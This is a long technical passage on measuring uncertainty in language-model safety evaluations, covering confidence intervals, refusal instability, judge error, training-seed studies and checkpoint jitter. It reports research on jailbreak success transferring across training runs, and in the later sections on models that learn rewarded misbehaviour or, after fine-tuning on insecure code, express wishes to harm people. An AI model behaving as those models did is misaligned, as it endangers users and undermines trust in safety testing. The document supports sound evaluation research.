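Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how inaccurate the usual bell-curve confidence interval is on small tests. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The nominal 95% bell-curve interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, were also too narrow.

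Low failure rates make the problem worse. If the true rate is 1%, about 13% of tests with 200 prompts will show no failures. The interval then has no width, so it misses the true rate in at least those 13% of tests.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

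The Wilson interval is centred slightly closer to 50% than the ordinary interval, and its width is never zero. For the run that failed on 8 of 400 prompts, the ordinary interval was 0.6% to 3.4%, and the Wilson interval is 1.0% to 3.9%. The upper end matters most in a safety report, and the ordinary formula put it half a percentage point too low.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing the evaluator's beliefs before the test. With a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, 8 failures and 392 safe answers give a Beta(9, 393) distribution, whose middle 95% also runs from 1.0% to 3.9%. Critics usually object that the choice of prior is arbitrary. When Bowyer and colleagues tried the flat prior on simulated models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, the resulting interval generally still did no worse than the ordinary one.

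The Wilson interval assumes one independent answer per prompt, so it doesn't suit repeated answers or grouped prompts. Clustered standard errors don't solve this on small tests, because they also rely on a normal approximation. In the simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every test size.

### How often refusals change

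Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, repeated a safety test on four fixed models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The 876 prompts were harmful requests without jailbreaks, taken from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

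Larsen's flip rate is the share of prompts whose answers didn't all get the same label. Over five answers, it averaged 7.8% across the four models at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. At temperature 1, Gemma's flip rate was 12.6% and Llama's was 23.6%.

The error in the failure rate can be much smaller than the 19.4% flip rate. Model A, with its 5% chance of failing on every prompt, would flip on about 23% of prompts over five answers and on 64% over twenty. Yet its failure rate on 876 prompts would have a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points with one answer each, because most of the flips cancel out in the average. Many of Larsen's flips also involve partial compliance. Over all 20 answers per prompt, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, but 17.8% when partial answers counted as unsafe and 11.4% when they counted as safe.

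The flips were concentrated in certain kinds of request, so these models resemble Model C more than Model A. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword. For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable.

For Llama, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends collecting more answers per prompt at higher temperatures. But the majority label is a poor target for a safety test. If a prompt gets a harmful answer two times in five, a majority vote counts it as refused, even though it should add 0.4 to the number of failures and a user who keeps trying will soon get the harmful answer. Among the 454 model-prompt pairs with at least one full compliance, the median expected number of attempts to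 get one was two.

### Judge error

Some of these flips come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text all five times for 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. For Llama, this happened on 1 of 643 prompts with identical answers. If the judge grades each answer separately, $V_{\text{within}}$ already includes these random errors, so repeated answers average them out.

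Consistent errors don't average out, and no term in the variance formula covers them. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the models. It agreed with the first judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Haiku labelled 8.3% of the answers as full compliance, and Llama labelled 5.6%. The disagreement went almost entirely one way. Haiku found full compliance in 940 answers that Llama had called refusals, and the reverse happened 6 times.

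False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge misses 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. A true failure rate of 5% would be measured as 5.5%, which is tolerable, but a true rate of 1% would be measured as 1.9%. To estimate the judge's two error rates, evaluators need people to label a sample of the answers, including some that the judge passed as safe.

### Hardware and settings

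*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nine small reasoning models on mathematics tests. One of the tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Across 20 sampling seeds, the paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, since independent answers to 30 questions can't have a true standard deviation above about 9 points. In the main results, which use ten seeds for AIME'24, the models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B have standard deviations of 3.3 to 7.7 points on that test. On MATH500, which has 500 problems and was run with three seeds, the same models have standard deviations of at most 1.9 points. A retest on different machines or with different software may also give a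 different result.

They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. When that score is used to estimate accuracy on similar problems, the variance formula gives a standard error of about 8.3 points for one run and 6.9 for the average of ten. The reduction is small because the test still has only 30 problems.

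Hochlehnert and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time. Changing the temperature moved average accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens when sampling, moved it by up to 8. The same model's accuracy on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different hardware. Some of that variation is sampling noise, because even with ten seeds per cluster, chance alone would typically put 3 to 6 points between the best and worst of the five. Switching between two evaluation programs made no difference for one model and a 4.5-point difference for another, but with only three seeds each, that difference could also be chance.

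These are small models on short mathematics tests, and a refusal rate may be less sensitive to hardware. The temperature, answer length limit and prompt template are choices, so the error bar for a claim about one configuration shouldn't include their effects. Evaluators have to record these settings and keep them the same for every model they compare. If they have to change machines or software between two tests, they can rerun the old checkpoint on the new setup. Any shift in its score beyond the retest noise is due to the setup rather than the new model.

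## Retraining with new seeds

Retesting a fixed model shows only how much its results vary with the same weights. The only direct way to find out how another run of the same recipe would perform is to train one. In a seed study, researchers train the model several times, changing only the seed, and give each resulting model the same test. The variance in results across models, minus the variance from test noise, estimates the between-run variance.

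### Designing the study

Which training stage to reseed depends on the claim being made. New post-training seeds are enough unless the developer plans to pretrain again. To cover both stages, researchers can post-train each of several pretraining runs with at least two seeds. Models built on the same base differ only because of post-training, so any additional variation between models built on different bases comes from pretraining.

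Suppose three base models each get two post-training seeds, and the failure rates are 4% and 6%, 7% and 7%, and 10% and 8%. The variance within the pairs averages 1.33 squared points, so the standard deviation from post-training is about 1.2 points. The averages of the pairs are 5%, 7% and 9%, with a variance of 4. That variance still includes half of the post-training variance, or 0.67, because each average covers only two seeds. Subtracting it leaves 3.33, so the standard deviation from pretraining is about 1.8 points. On a small test, noise from the sampled answers would inflate the post-training figure.

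Keeping the recipe and the test the same is hard in a project that lasts months. Partway through their study, Chang and colleagues changed how the training software splits its work across graphics processors, which made post-training about twice as fast. They checked the change on one model before adopting it, and later post-trained twelve models both ways with the same seeds. Refusal rates on the seven sources of prompts differed between the two versions by at most 2.2 points.

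Collecting several answers per prompt also helps. In Larsen's tests, refusals changed even though the models stayed the same. With only one answer per prompt, a careless reader would attribute such changes to the seed.

Studies usually use three runs, which is enough to show that runs differ a lot but not to measure well how much. If the failure rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three runs, 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Small studies can also miss rare failures. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, three runs will include no bad one 73% of the time, and it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing one.

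For a comparison of two recipes, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give the standard formula for the number of runs per recipe:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the recipes. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With their estimate of 4.4 points for $\sigma$, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per recipe and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40, both more than they could do.

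### Whether retrained models fail on the same prompts

In the largest seed study of refusals, Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would give a model with the same weak spots. Their base models came from DataDecide, a public collection that includes three pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model for each of 25 data recipes. They post-trained each of these 75 base models twice, with different seeds, which gave 150 models. Each model answered the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, which gave a failure rate for every model on every prompt.

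To compare two models, they calculated the correlation between the two lists of failure rates. A correlation of 1 means that the rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would fall short of 1, so the researchers applied a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

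Each $\rho$ is the correlation a model would have with itself on a fresh set of 20 answers, estimated by comparing its odd-numbered and even-numbered answers. For one data recipe, $\rho$ was about 0.945 and the raw correlation between models from the same pretraining run was 0.930, so the corrected correlation was about 0.984.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | A prompt that nearly always works on one also nearly always works on the other | A lead of 10 to 20 points between two jailbreak types reverses |
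|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run (new post-training seed) | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only (new pretraining run) | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Nearly all of the drop comes with the new pretraining run, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. The three correlations had the same order in all 25 recipes, and using different safety examples on one recipe barely changed the gap between the first two rows. Each run's failures are so characteristic that 50 random prompts were enough to match a model to its sibling among all 75 runs 98% of the time.

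Red-teaming results for one model therefore depend partly on its pretraining run. The most successful of 91 jailbreak types stayed the most successful in 67% of model pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Some of this instability is noise, since each type had only 5 to 24 prompts. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on a model from another run of the same recipe, so an old list of successful attacks remains mostly useful.

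### How much the average failure rate changes

A high correlation doesn't guarantee similar failure rates, because one model could fail more often than another on every prompt and still correlate perfectly with it. Chang and colleagues therefore split the variance of the average failure rate across the 150 models. The data recipe accounts for 49% of it (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are so wide that even the order of the three is uncertain. The data matters much more for the average failure rate than for which prompts fail.

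If researchers train one model per recipe, its failure rate estimates the recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation among the recipes' averages. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons gave the opposite order from the averages over all six models per recipe. Collecting more test answers would barely reduce the error, because with about 64,000 answers per model, random sampling adds at most 0.2 points.

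Training three base models per recipe, with one post-training seed each, reduces the standard error of each recipe's average to 1.99 points. If both the recipe averages and the errors follow bell curves, about one comparison in six would still rank the two recipes in the wrong order. With a single model per recipe, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so a gap has to exceed roughly 9.5 points to be statistically significant. These figures don't apply to a model that fails on 5% of prompts. The models in the study fail on about half of them, according to the judge, and failure rates can vary much more around 50% than around 5%.

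Post-training seeds can also matter a good deal. To check their pipeline, the researchers repeated the published post-training of another model, OLMo 2 1B. They had preregistered a plan to stop if refusal rates on any source of prompts differed from the published model's by more than 3 points. The rate on one source was off by 5.2 points, but they went ahead anyway. Their two post-training seeds differed by 5.6 points on that source, so the tolerance was narrower than the difference between seeds. In a follow-up, changing only the seed of the last post-training stage moved refusal rates by 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the source. Repeating the run with identical seeds moved them by at most 1.6 points.

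### Repeating a run with its own seed

Reusing a seed doesn't reproduce the same weak spots. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models two more times with its original seed, starting weights and data order. The average correlation between the three runs was 0.844, which is much closer to the 0.814 for runs of that recipe with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models from the same run.

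Small numerical differences in the graphics processors' calculations are enough to make runs with the same seed diverge. In a separate probe with three runs from one seed, nearly all the weight tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the model) already differed after the first training step, though only by a few parts in a million. Such differences grow over tens of thousands of steps. By the end of training, the weights of a same-seed rerun were about 94% as far from the original run's weights as the weights of a different-seed run were.

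A developer who loses the weights of a tested model can't recreate it from the seed. In a seed study, a rerun with the old seed is nearly as informative as a run with a new one. The researchers also trained models that shared only the starting weights or only the data order with an earlier run, and sharing either one didn't make the failures detectably more alike. Studies that vary just one of the two therefore probably miss little by keeping the other fixed, at least in models of this kind. Post-training is far more repeatable. When the researchers post-trained twelve models twice with the same seeds, the average corrected correlation between the two runs was 0.9999.

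### Judge errors and the 1-billion limit

The judge, WildGuard, often labels a refusal as a failure. Its accuracy was 88%, below the 90% or more that the researchers had predicted. Its labels give an average failure rate of 52.8%, but an audit with human labels lowers the estimate to 27.8% (95% interval 23.0% to 32.4%). The study's absolute failure rates are therefore unreliable, and the 3.44-point standard error is also based on the judge's labels.

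Judge errors could also distort the correlations. Models from the same pretraining run write very similar answers, so a judge that mislabels one model's answers will probably mislabel the other's in the same way, making the two seem more alike than they are. To check, two of the authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels. With the human labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for models that shared a run than for models that shared only a recipe. The difference was 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same answers. The judge may have exaggerated the gap somewhat, but the interval for the human figure, 0.036 to 0.294, excludes zero.

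The bigger limitation is model size. No model in the study has more than 1 billion parameters, all come from one family of pretraining runs, and the researchers left out the later reinforcement-learning stages of the original post-training recipe. The gap in correlation between models that share a run and models that share a recipe was 0.20 at 150 million parameters, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at 1 billion. These three results are too few to extrapolate from to an assistant hundreds of times larger.

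### Seeds in fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune someone else's model on their own data instead of pretraining one. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the fine-tuning seed affects safety. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary instruction datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They used five seeds for each of the four combinations, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and tested every checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the failure rate was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

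Some of that 9-point gap could come from the test itself. At a failure rate of about 0.775, one test with 440 prompts has a standard error of 2.0 points, and five equally unsafe models would typically show a gap of 4.6 points between the highest and the lowest. A 9-point gap would appear in about one in 80 such sets of five. But this gap was the largest among at least 20 sets (four combinations at five checkpoints), so if the sets were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in at least one of them about one time in five.

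That calculation overestimates the differences chance would produce, because the 2.0 points include variation from the choice of prompts, and all five models answered the same prompts. Only the within-prompt part of the variance can produce chance differences between the models. If that part is half of the total, the standard error is 1.4 points and the typical gap is 3.3, which makes a gap of 9 points very unlikely, even as the largest of 20. So the seed probably did matter, but 9 points overstates its typical effect. Fraser and colleagues also found differences between seeds at temperature 0, where random sampling contributes nothing.

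Their main finding held in all four combinations. Fine-tuning raised the failure rate well above the original model's, even though the data contained nothing harmful. A single seed would have been enough to show this increase, but not to show that some remedy lowers the failure rate from 0.82 to 0.73. Nor would it have settled whether a higher temperature makes the Llama models less safe, since the ranges for the two temperatures overlap.

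Some remedies have effects that are large compared with the variation between seeds. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) compares its safety training with ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. The model's measured sensitivity to the prompt template is 23.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and 11.9 with the safety training, with standard deviations between seeds of 2.4 and 1.0 respectively. The difference is about eight times its standard error.

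### Seeds and capability scores

Capability tests have been the subject of more seed studies than safety tests, and most of those show smaller differences. Madaan and colleagues report the standard deviation between their ten 7-billion-parameter runs next to the usual 95% interval for a single run. They observe that the first is generally well below the second. However, the interval's half-width is 1.96 standard errors, so a fair comparison has to divide it by 1.96 first:

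| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Standard error of one run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

On this basis, the spread between runs exceeds the standard error on 5 of the 14 tests they list, including the last two here. An evaluator who reported only the standard error for those tests would leave out the larger of the two sources of uncertainty about the recipe. On tests like COPA, the spread is smaller than the standard error because all ten runs answered the same questions, so the chance selection of questions affected them all alike.

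In the 50 smaller runs of van der Wal and colleagues, accuracy was also mostly consistent from seed to seed. Agreement on individual answers peaked at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 early in training, when the models were just beginning to give non-random answers. It then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there, even though further training made the models more accurate. The two outlier runs were both among the ten with 410 million parameters, the largest size in the study. Anyone who had trained only three of those ten would have had a 47% chance of missing both outliers.

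Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a much larger spread in August 2026. While fine-tuning large models to reason in Greek, they spent several weeks building new datasets to improve a disappointing accuracy score. They then trained one configuration, based on a 35-billion-parameter model, with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This spread was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had been interpreting, and they had to discard five conclusions they had already written down.

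They describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 items. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.5 times as large. But with three runs, the true standard deviation between seeds could be from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the ratio is only a rough estimate.

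The second run scored low mainly because it did much worse on logic questions (35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0) and, on 41% of questions, never gave its answer in the requested form, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The authors suspect that runs fail occasionally, rather than that scores are spread evenly across seeds. Other properties varied little. All three models reasoned in Greek practically all the time, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the seed spread measured on one metric applies to another.

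*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve a language model, reports a similar pattern. Across three training seeds of a 4-billion-parameter model, most standard deviations are between one and three points. For the model trained with one agent's setup, the standard deviation is 0.7 points on medical questions and 6.9 on programming.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns from its own randomly sampled attempts, which adds a source of variation that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have. One might therefore expect reinforcement-learning runs to differ more from each other than fine-tuning runs do.

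Two 2026 papers on capability suggest otherwise. *Correctness vs Efficiency* repeats its training on programming problems with three seeds for each of three settings. The standard deviation of the pass rate is about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and at most about half a point for 32-billion-parameter models. As in the Greek study, the spread depends on the metric. In one of the 32-billion settings, the standard deviation is 0.5 points for the pass rate but 1.3 points for the share of programs that fail by exceeding resource limits.

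*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three training runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. Average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the paper's core tests (standard deviation 0.8 points) and from 26.5% to 28.5% on others (1.0 points). The runs differed in more than their seeds, since one used a different learning rate and they were not all tested at the same training step. On the smaller individual tests, scores varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, which the paper attributes mostly to test noise.

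The safety results are less reassuring. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) studies models that learn misbehaviour, such as giving risky advice, because the training rewards it, and compares ways to keep that misbehaviour from spreading beyond the situations in which it was learned. The misbehaviour begins at widely different points in training depending on the seed. Only one of the datasets tried for this purpose prevented the spread with every seed. With each of the others, and with a rival method based on prompting, the misbehaviour spread in at least one seed, so a researcher who trained only one run might have judged any of them successful.

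An average over seeds is misleading for behaviour like this. Suppose three runs each jump from no misbehaviour to constant misbehaviour, the first at step 100, the second at step 200 and the third at step 300. Their average rises in three even steps, which suggests a gradual decline in safety that happened in none of the runs. *Inoculation Midtraining* warns that its averaged plot hides the variation in onset. It is better to plot every run separately and report how many had started misbehaving by a given step. It is unknown how often this happens when the rewards aren't deliberately bad.

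### When retraining costs too much

Retraining with new seeds takes so much compute that no developer will repeat its largest pretraining run ten times to put an error bar on a refusal rate. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Each run used 256 A100 graphics processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,000 processor-hours, for a total of about 150,000.

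The objection holds for the largest models, and the extra runs are unnecessary for a claim about one released model. A developer making a claim about the training recipe or a successor model can still get part of the answer more cheaply.

One option is to train several small models with the same recipe and different seeds. Chang and colleagues used about 745 H200 GPU-hours, or four days on eight GPUs, to pretrain one model with 1 billion parameters. For some questions, public collections such as DataDecide make new training runs unnecessary. Small models alone can't show whether the spread across seeds changes with model size, and the evidence on that is mixed. The programming models varied less at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, while the only outliers in the PolyPythias runs were at the largest size. A small model may also lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous. Training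 models at two or three sizes at least shows whether the spread shrinks or grows as size increases.

A second option is to keep the base model and repeat only the post-training. This took Chang and colleagues about 30 H200-hours per model, plus 2 for testing, so they could have made and tested more than 20 such models with the compute for one pretraining run. This option misses the variance from pretraining, which matters unless the successor will use the same base model. By their figures, even an unlimited number of post-training seeds on one base model would leave a standard error of roughly 2.7 points in the recipe's average failure rate, down from 3.44. The correlation of 0.984 between models that share a base model would also give the false impression that red-teaming results carry over almost perfectly to a new pretraining run.

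A developer can also branch a single pretraining run by returning to a saved checkpoint and continuing from it several times, each time with the remaining data in a different order. Branching for the last 1% of a run like those of Madaan and colleagues would take about 150 A100-hours per branch. Even late branches can reveal differences in behavior. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2026) in which branches that differed only in their last 1% of tokens refused differently after identical post-training. However, the branches had different final data, so the result doesn't measure chance alone.

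Branches miss any variation that arises before the split, which may be most of the variation between runs. In the same-seed reruns, the weights were already about 85% as far apart as those of different-seed runs by step 2,500 of 69,369. Distance between weights is not the same as difference in behaviour, but it suggests that a branch would have to start very early to capture most of the variation, and would then need nearly as much compute as a full run. Late checkpoints of the same run, which take even less compute than branches, also miss this early variation.

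Reseeded post-training and branching both tend to understate the variance of full retraining. A large spread from either is therefore good evidence that the recipe is unstable, but a small spread does not show that it is stable. Small replicas can overstate or understate the variance.

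## Comparing checkpoints and naming the one that was tested

Developers often have results from several late checkpoints of the same run, because the checkpoints already exist and testing one takes little compute. These results can't replace those from new training runs, and they rarely match each other. Suppose one checkpoint has a failure rate of 5% and the next has 7%, and the gap is larger than retests of a single checkpoint would produce. The gap may be jitter, meaning that the rate moves up and down between checkpoints with no overall direction, or part of a trend, in which further training steadily makes the model more or less safe. If the developer picks the 5% checkpoint because of its score and reports that score, a selection effect makes the model look better than it is.

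If a claim isn't limited to one stopping point in training, its error bar should include the jitter between checkpoints. A trend across checkpoints is a separate finding. Selection effects bias the result, and a wider error bar doesn't correct that bias.

### Jitter near the end of training

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much benchmark scores move near the end of pretraining. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, had a range of 1.7 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. All 30 checkpoints answered the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the movement.

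Whether 0.4 points matters depends on how far apart the models being compared are. Heineman and colleagues therefore define a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k| \,/\, \bar m}{s \,/\, \bar m_{\text{run}}}$$

The $m_j$ are the final scores of models trained with similar amounts of compute, and $\bar m$ is their average. In the denominator, $s$ is the standard deviation over the last few checkpoints of one run, and $\bar m_{\text{run}}$ is the average over those checkpoints. Suppose the models' failure rates range from 4% to 10%, and the late checkpoints of each model have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the two averages are about equal, the ratio is 6. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the ratio would be 2, and the ranking of the models would depend heavily on which checkpoint the developer saved last.

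The signal-to-noise ratio predicts when small experiments are reliable. The researchers used small models to guess which of two datasets would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. The ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in the accuracy of these guesses, while signal alone and noise alone correlated poorly with accuracy. For 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the ratio was 21.0 on the easier ARC questions and 1.2 on the maths problems of GSM8K.

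A finer-grained score can raise the ratio. When Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, the ratio for GSM8K rose from 1.2 to 7.0. A safety evaluator could similarly measure the probability that an answer opens with a refusal, but this is only a proxy for the failure rate, because a model can open with a refusal and then comply. Heineman and colleagues also dropped the noisiest parts of a benchmark, which is risky in a safety test because the noisy category may be the one where the model is close to giving harmful answers.

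### Checkpoint jitter as a substitute for seeds

Jitter would be much more valuable if it could stand in for the spread between training runs, which is expensive to measure. To check, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, then compared the kinds of noise across benchmarks. The jitter of the last checkpoints explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights ($R^2 = 0.82$) and 86% of that from data order. It also explained 95% of the variation in jitter over a whole run, but that comparison involves no new seeds.

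In these figures, benchmarks with more jitter also vary more between runs, but the two spreads may differ in size. $R^2$ would still be 1 if the standard deviation between runs were exactly twice the jitter on every benchmark. Madaan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.80 points between seeds on ARC-Challenge, about double the 0.4 points of jitter. Their models were larger and their recipe was different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a developer who used jitter in place of the seed spread could easily make the error bar too narrow.

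The results do not extend to safety either. The 30 benchmarks test knowledge, maths and programming, and the runs cover only pretraining, whereas an assistant learns most of its refusals in post-training. The seed study of jailbreaks gives another reason for doubt, because its models had weak spots that were characteristic of their pretraining run and barely changed with a new post-training seed. Late checkpoints of one run probably share those weak spots too, so their failure rates could be nearly the same while a second run fails on quite different prompts. One could test this by post-training several late checkpoints from each of a few pretraining runs and comparing the spread within runs with the spread between them.

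Heineman and colleagues recommend using 20 checkpoints to estimate the jitter, because standard deviations from 20 checkpoints usually came within 20% of the value from 30. But the 20 were among those 30, so some of the agreement was built in. With 20 independent scores from a normal distribution, the estimate would fall within 20% of the true standard deviation only about 78% of the time.

### Telling jitter from a trend

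The order of the results helps to distinguish a trend from independent jitter between checkpoints. Suppose six successive checkpoints get a test so large that retest noise is negligible, and their failure rates are 5.0%, 6.1%, 4.6%, 4.4%, 5.9% and 5.7%. Another run produces the same six values in ascending order, from 4.4% to 6.1%. The averages and standard deviations are identical, but only the second run looks like a trend. Independent jitter alone would put six checkpoints in ascending order one time in 720.

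Heineman and colleagues use a formula that makes the same distinction for scores that should rise during training:

$$\text{total variation} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}|U_t - U_{t-1}| - (U_T - U_0)\right)$$

$U_t$ is the score at checkpoint $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps between checkpoints. The formula adds up all the movement and subtracts the net rise. In the first run above, the failure rate moves by 4.5 points in total and ends 0.7 points higher, which leaves 3.8 points over five steps, or 0.76 per step. In the second run, all 1.7 points of movement are net rise, so the total variation is zero. (For a falling failure rate, the net change has to go in without its minus sign.)

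Two checkpoints are too few to establish a trend. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to complete multi-step tasks, reports that one baseline agent succeeded on 87.4% of tasks at step 460 and 81.1% at step 500, with a standard error of 0.4 points for each. The gap is too large to be retest noise, and it isn't a selection effect because the researchers picked step 460 with a separate validation test. The agent did get worse, but we can't tell from two points whether it would have recovered by step 540. In another experiment in the same paper, the validation peak and the final checkpoint were five steps apart and scored 61.2% and 61.9%, which is no detectable difference.

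### Averaging over checkpoints

Since jitter has no lasting direction, averaging the scores of several late checkpoints removes some of it. Heineman and colleagues tried this when they used small models to predict the ranking of large ones. On the 30-task average, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, but the gain was small or absent on many individual benchmarks. Averaging also reduced the error on 20 of 30 tasks when they forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores from smaller models.

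*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, calculates the main score of each training run, for most of the methods it tests, as the mean success rate over the run's last five checkpoints, with 100 attempts per checkpoint. Averaging suits a paper that compares training methods, because the exact step at which a run stops is arbitrary.

Averaging results across checkpoints suits a released model less well, since users get only one checkpoint. If five checkpoints have failure rates of 4%, 5%, 4%, 5% and 12%, the average is 6%. If the developer releases the last one, users get a failure rate of 12%, twice the average. The average also doesn't show whether the checkpoints fail on the same prompts.

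The neighbours are still worth testing before a release. If they all fail at about 5% and the chosen checkpoint at 2%, the 2% may be luck, and the developer should retest that checkpoint with new prompts. (Averaging the weights of several checkpoints, which some developers do, is a different matter. It produces a new model, which needs its own test.)

### Misbehaviour that appears during fine-tuning

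In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. In the original demonstration, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations that weren't about programming.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned separate copies on secure code for comparison. They used two seeds for nearly every model and saved about eight checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, the model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. They counted a run as misaligned if the insecure-code version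 scored significantly lower than the secure-code version.

By that rule, two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. In the seven misaligned runs, the researchers went back from the last checkpoint until they found one with no significant difference:

| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment (of 40 steps) | Share of the coding task learned by then |
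|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | Step 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | Step 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs (71%), the model had learned at least 90% of the task by that checkpoint, and the average over all seven was 93%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment usually comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and that stopping earlier avoids it. That point is late relative to learning the task, but not necessarily late in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 had its last clean result a fifth of the way through its training steps.

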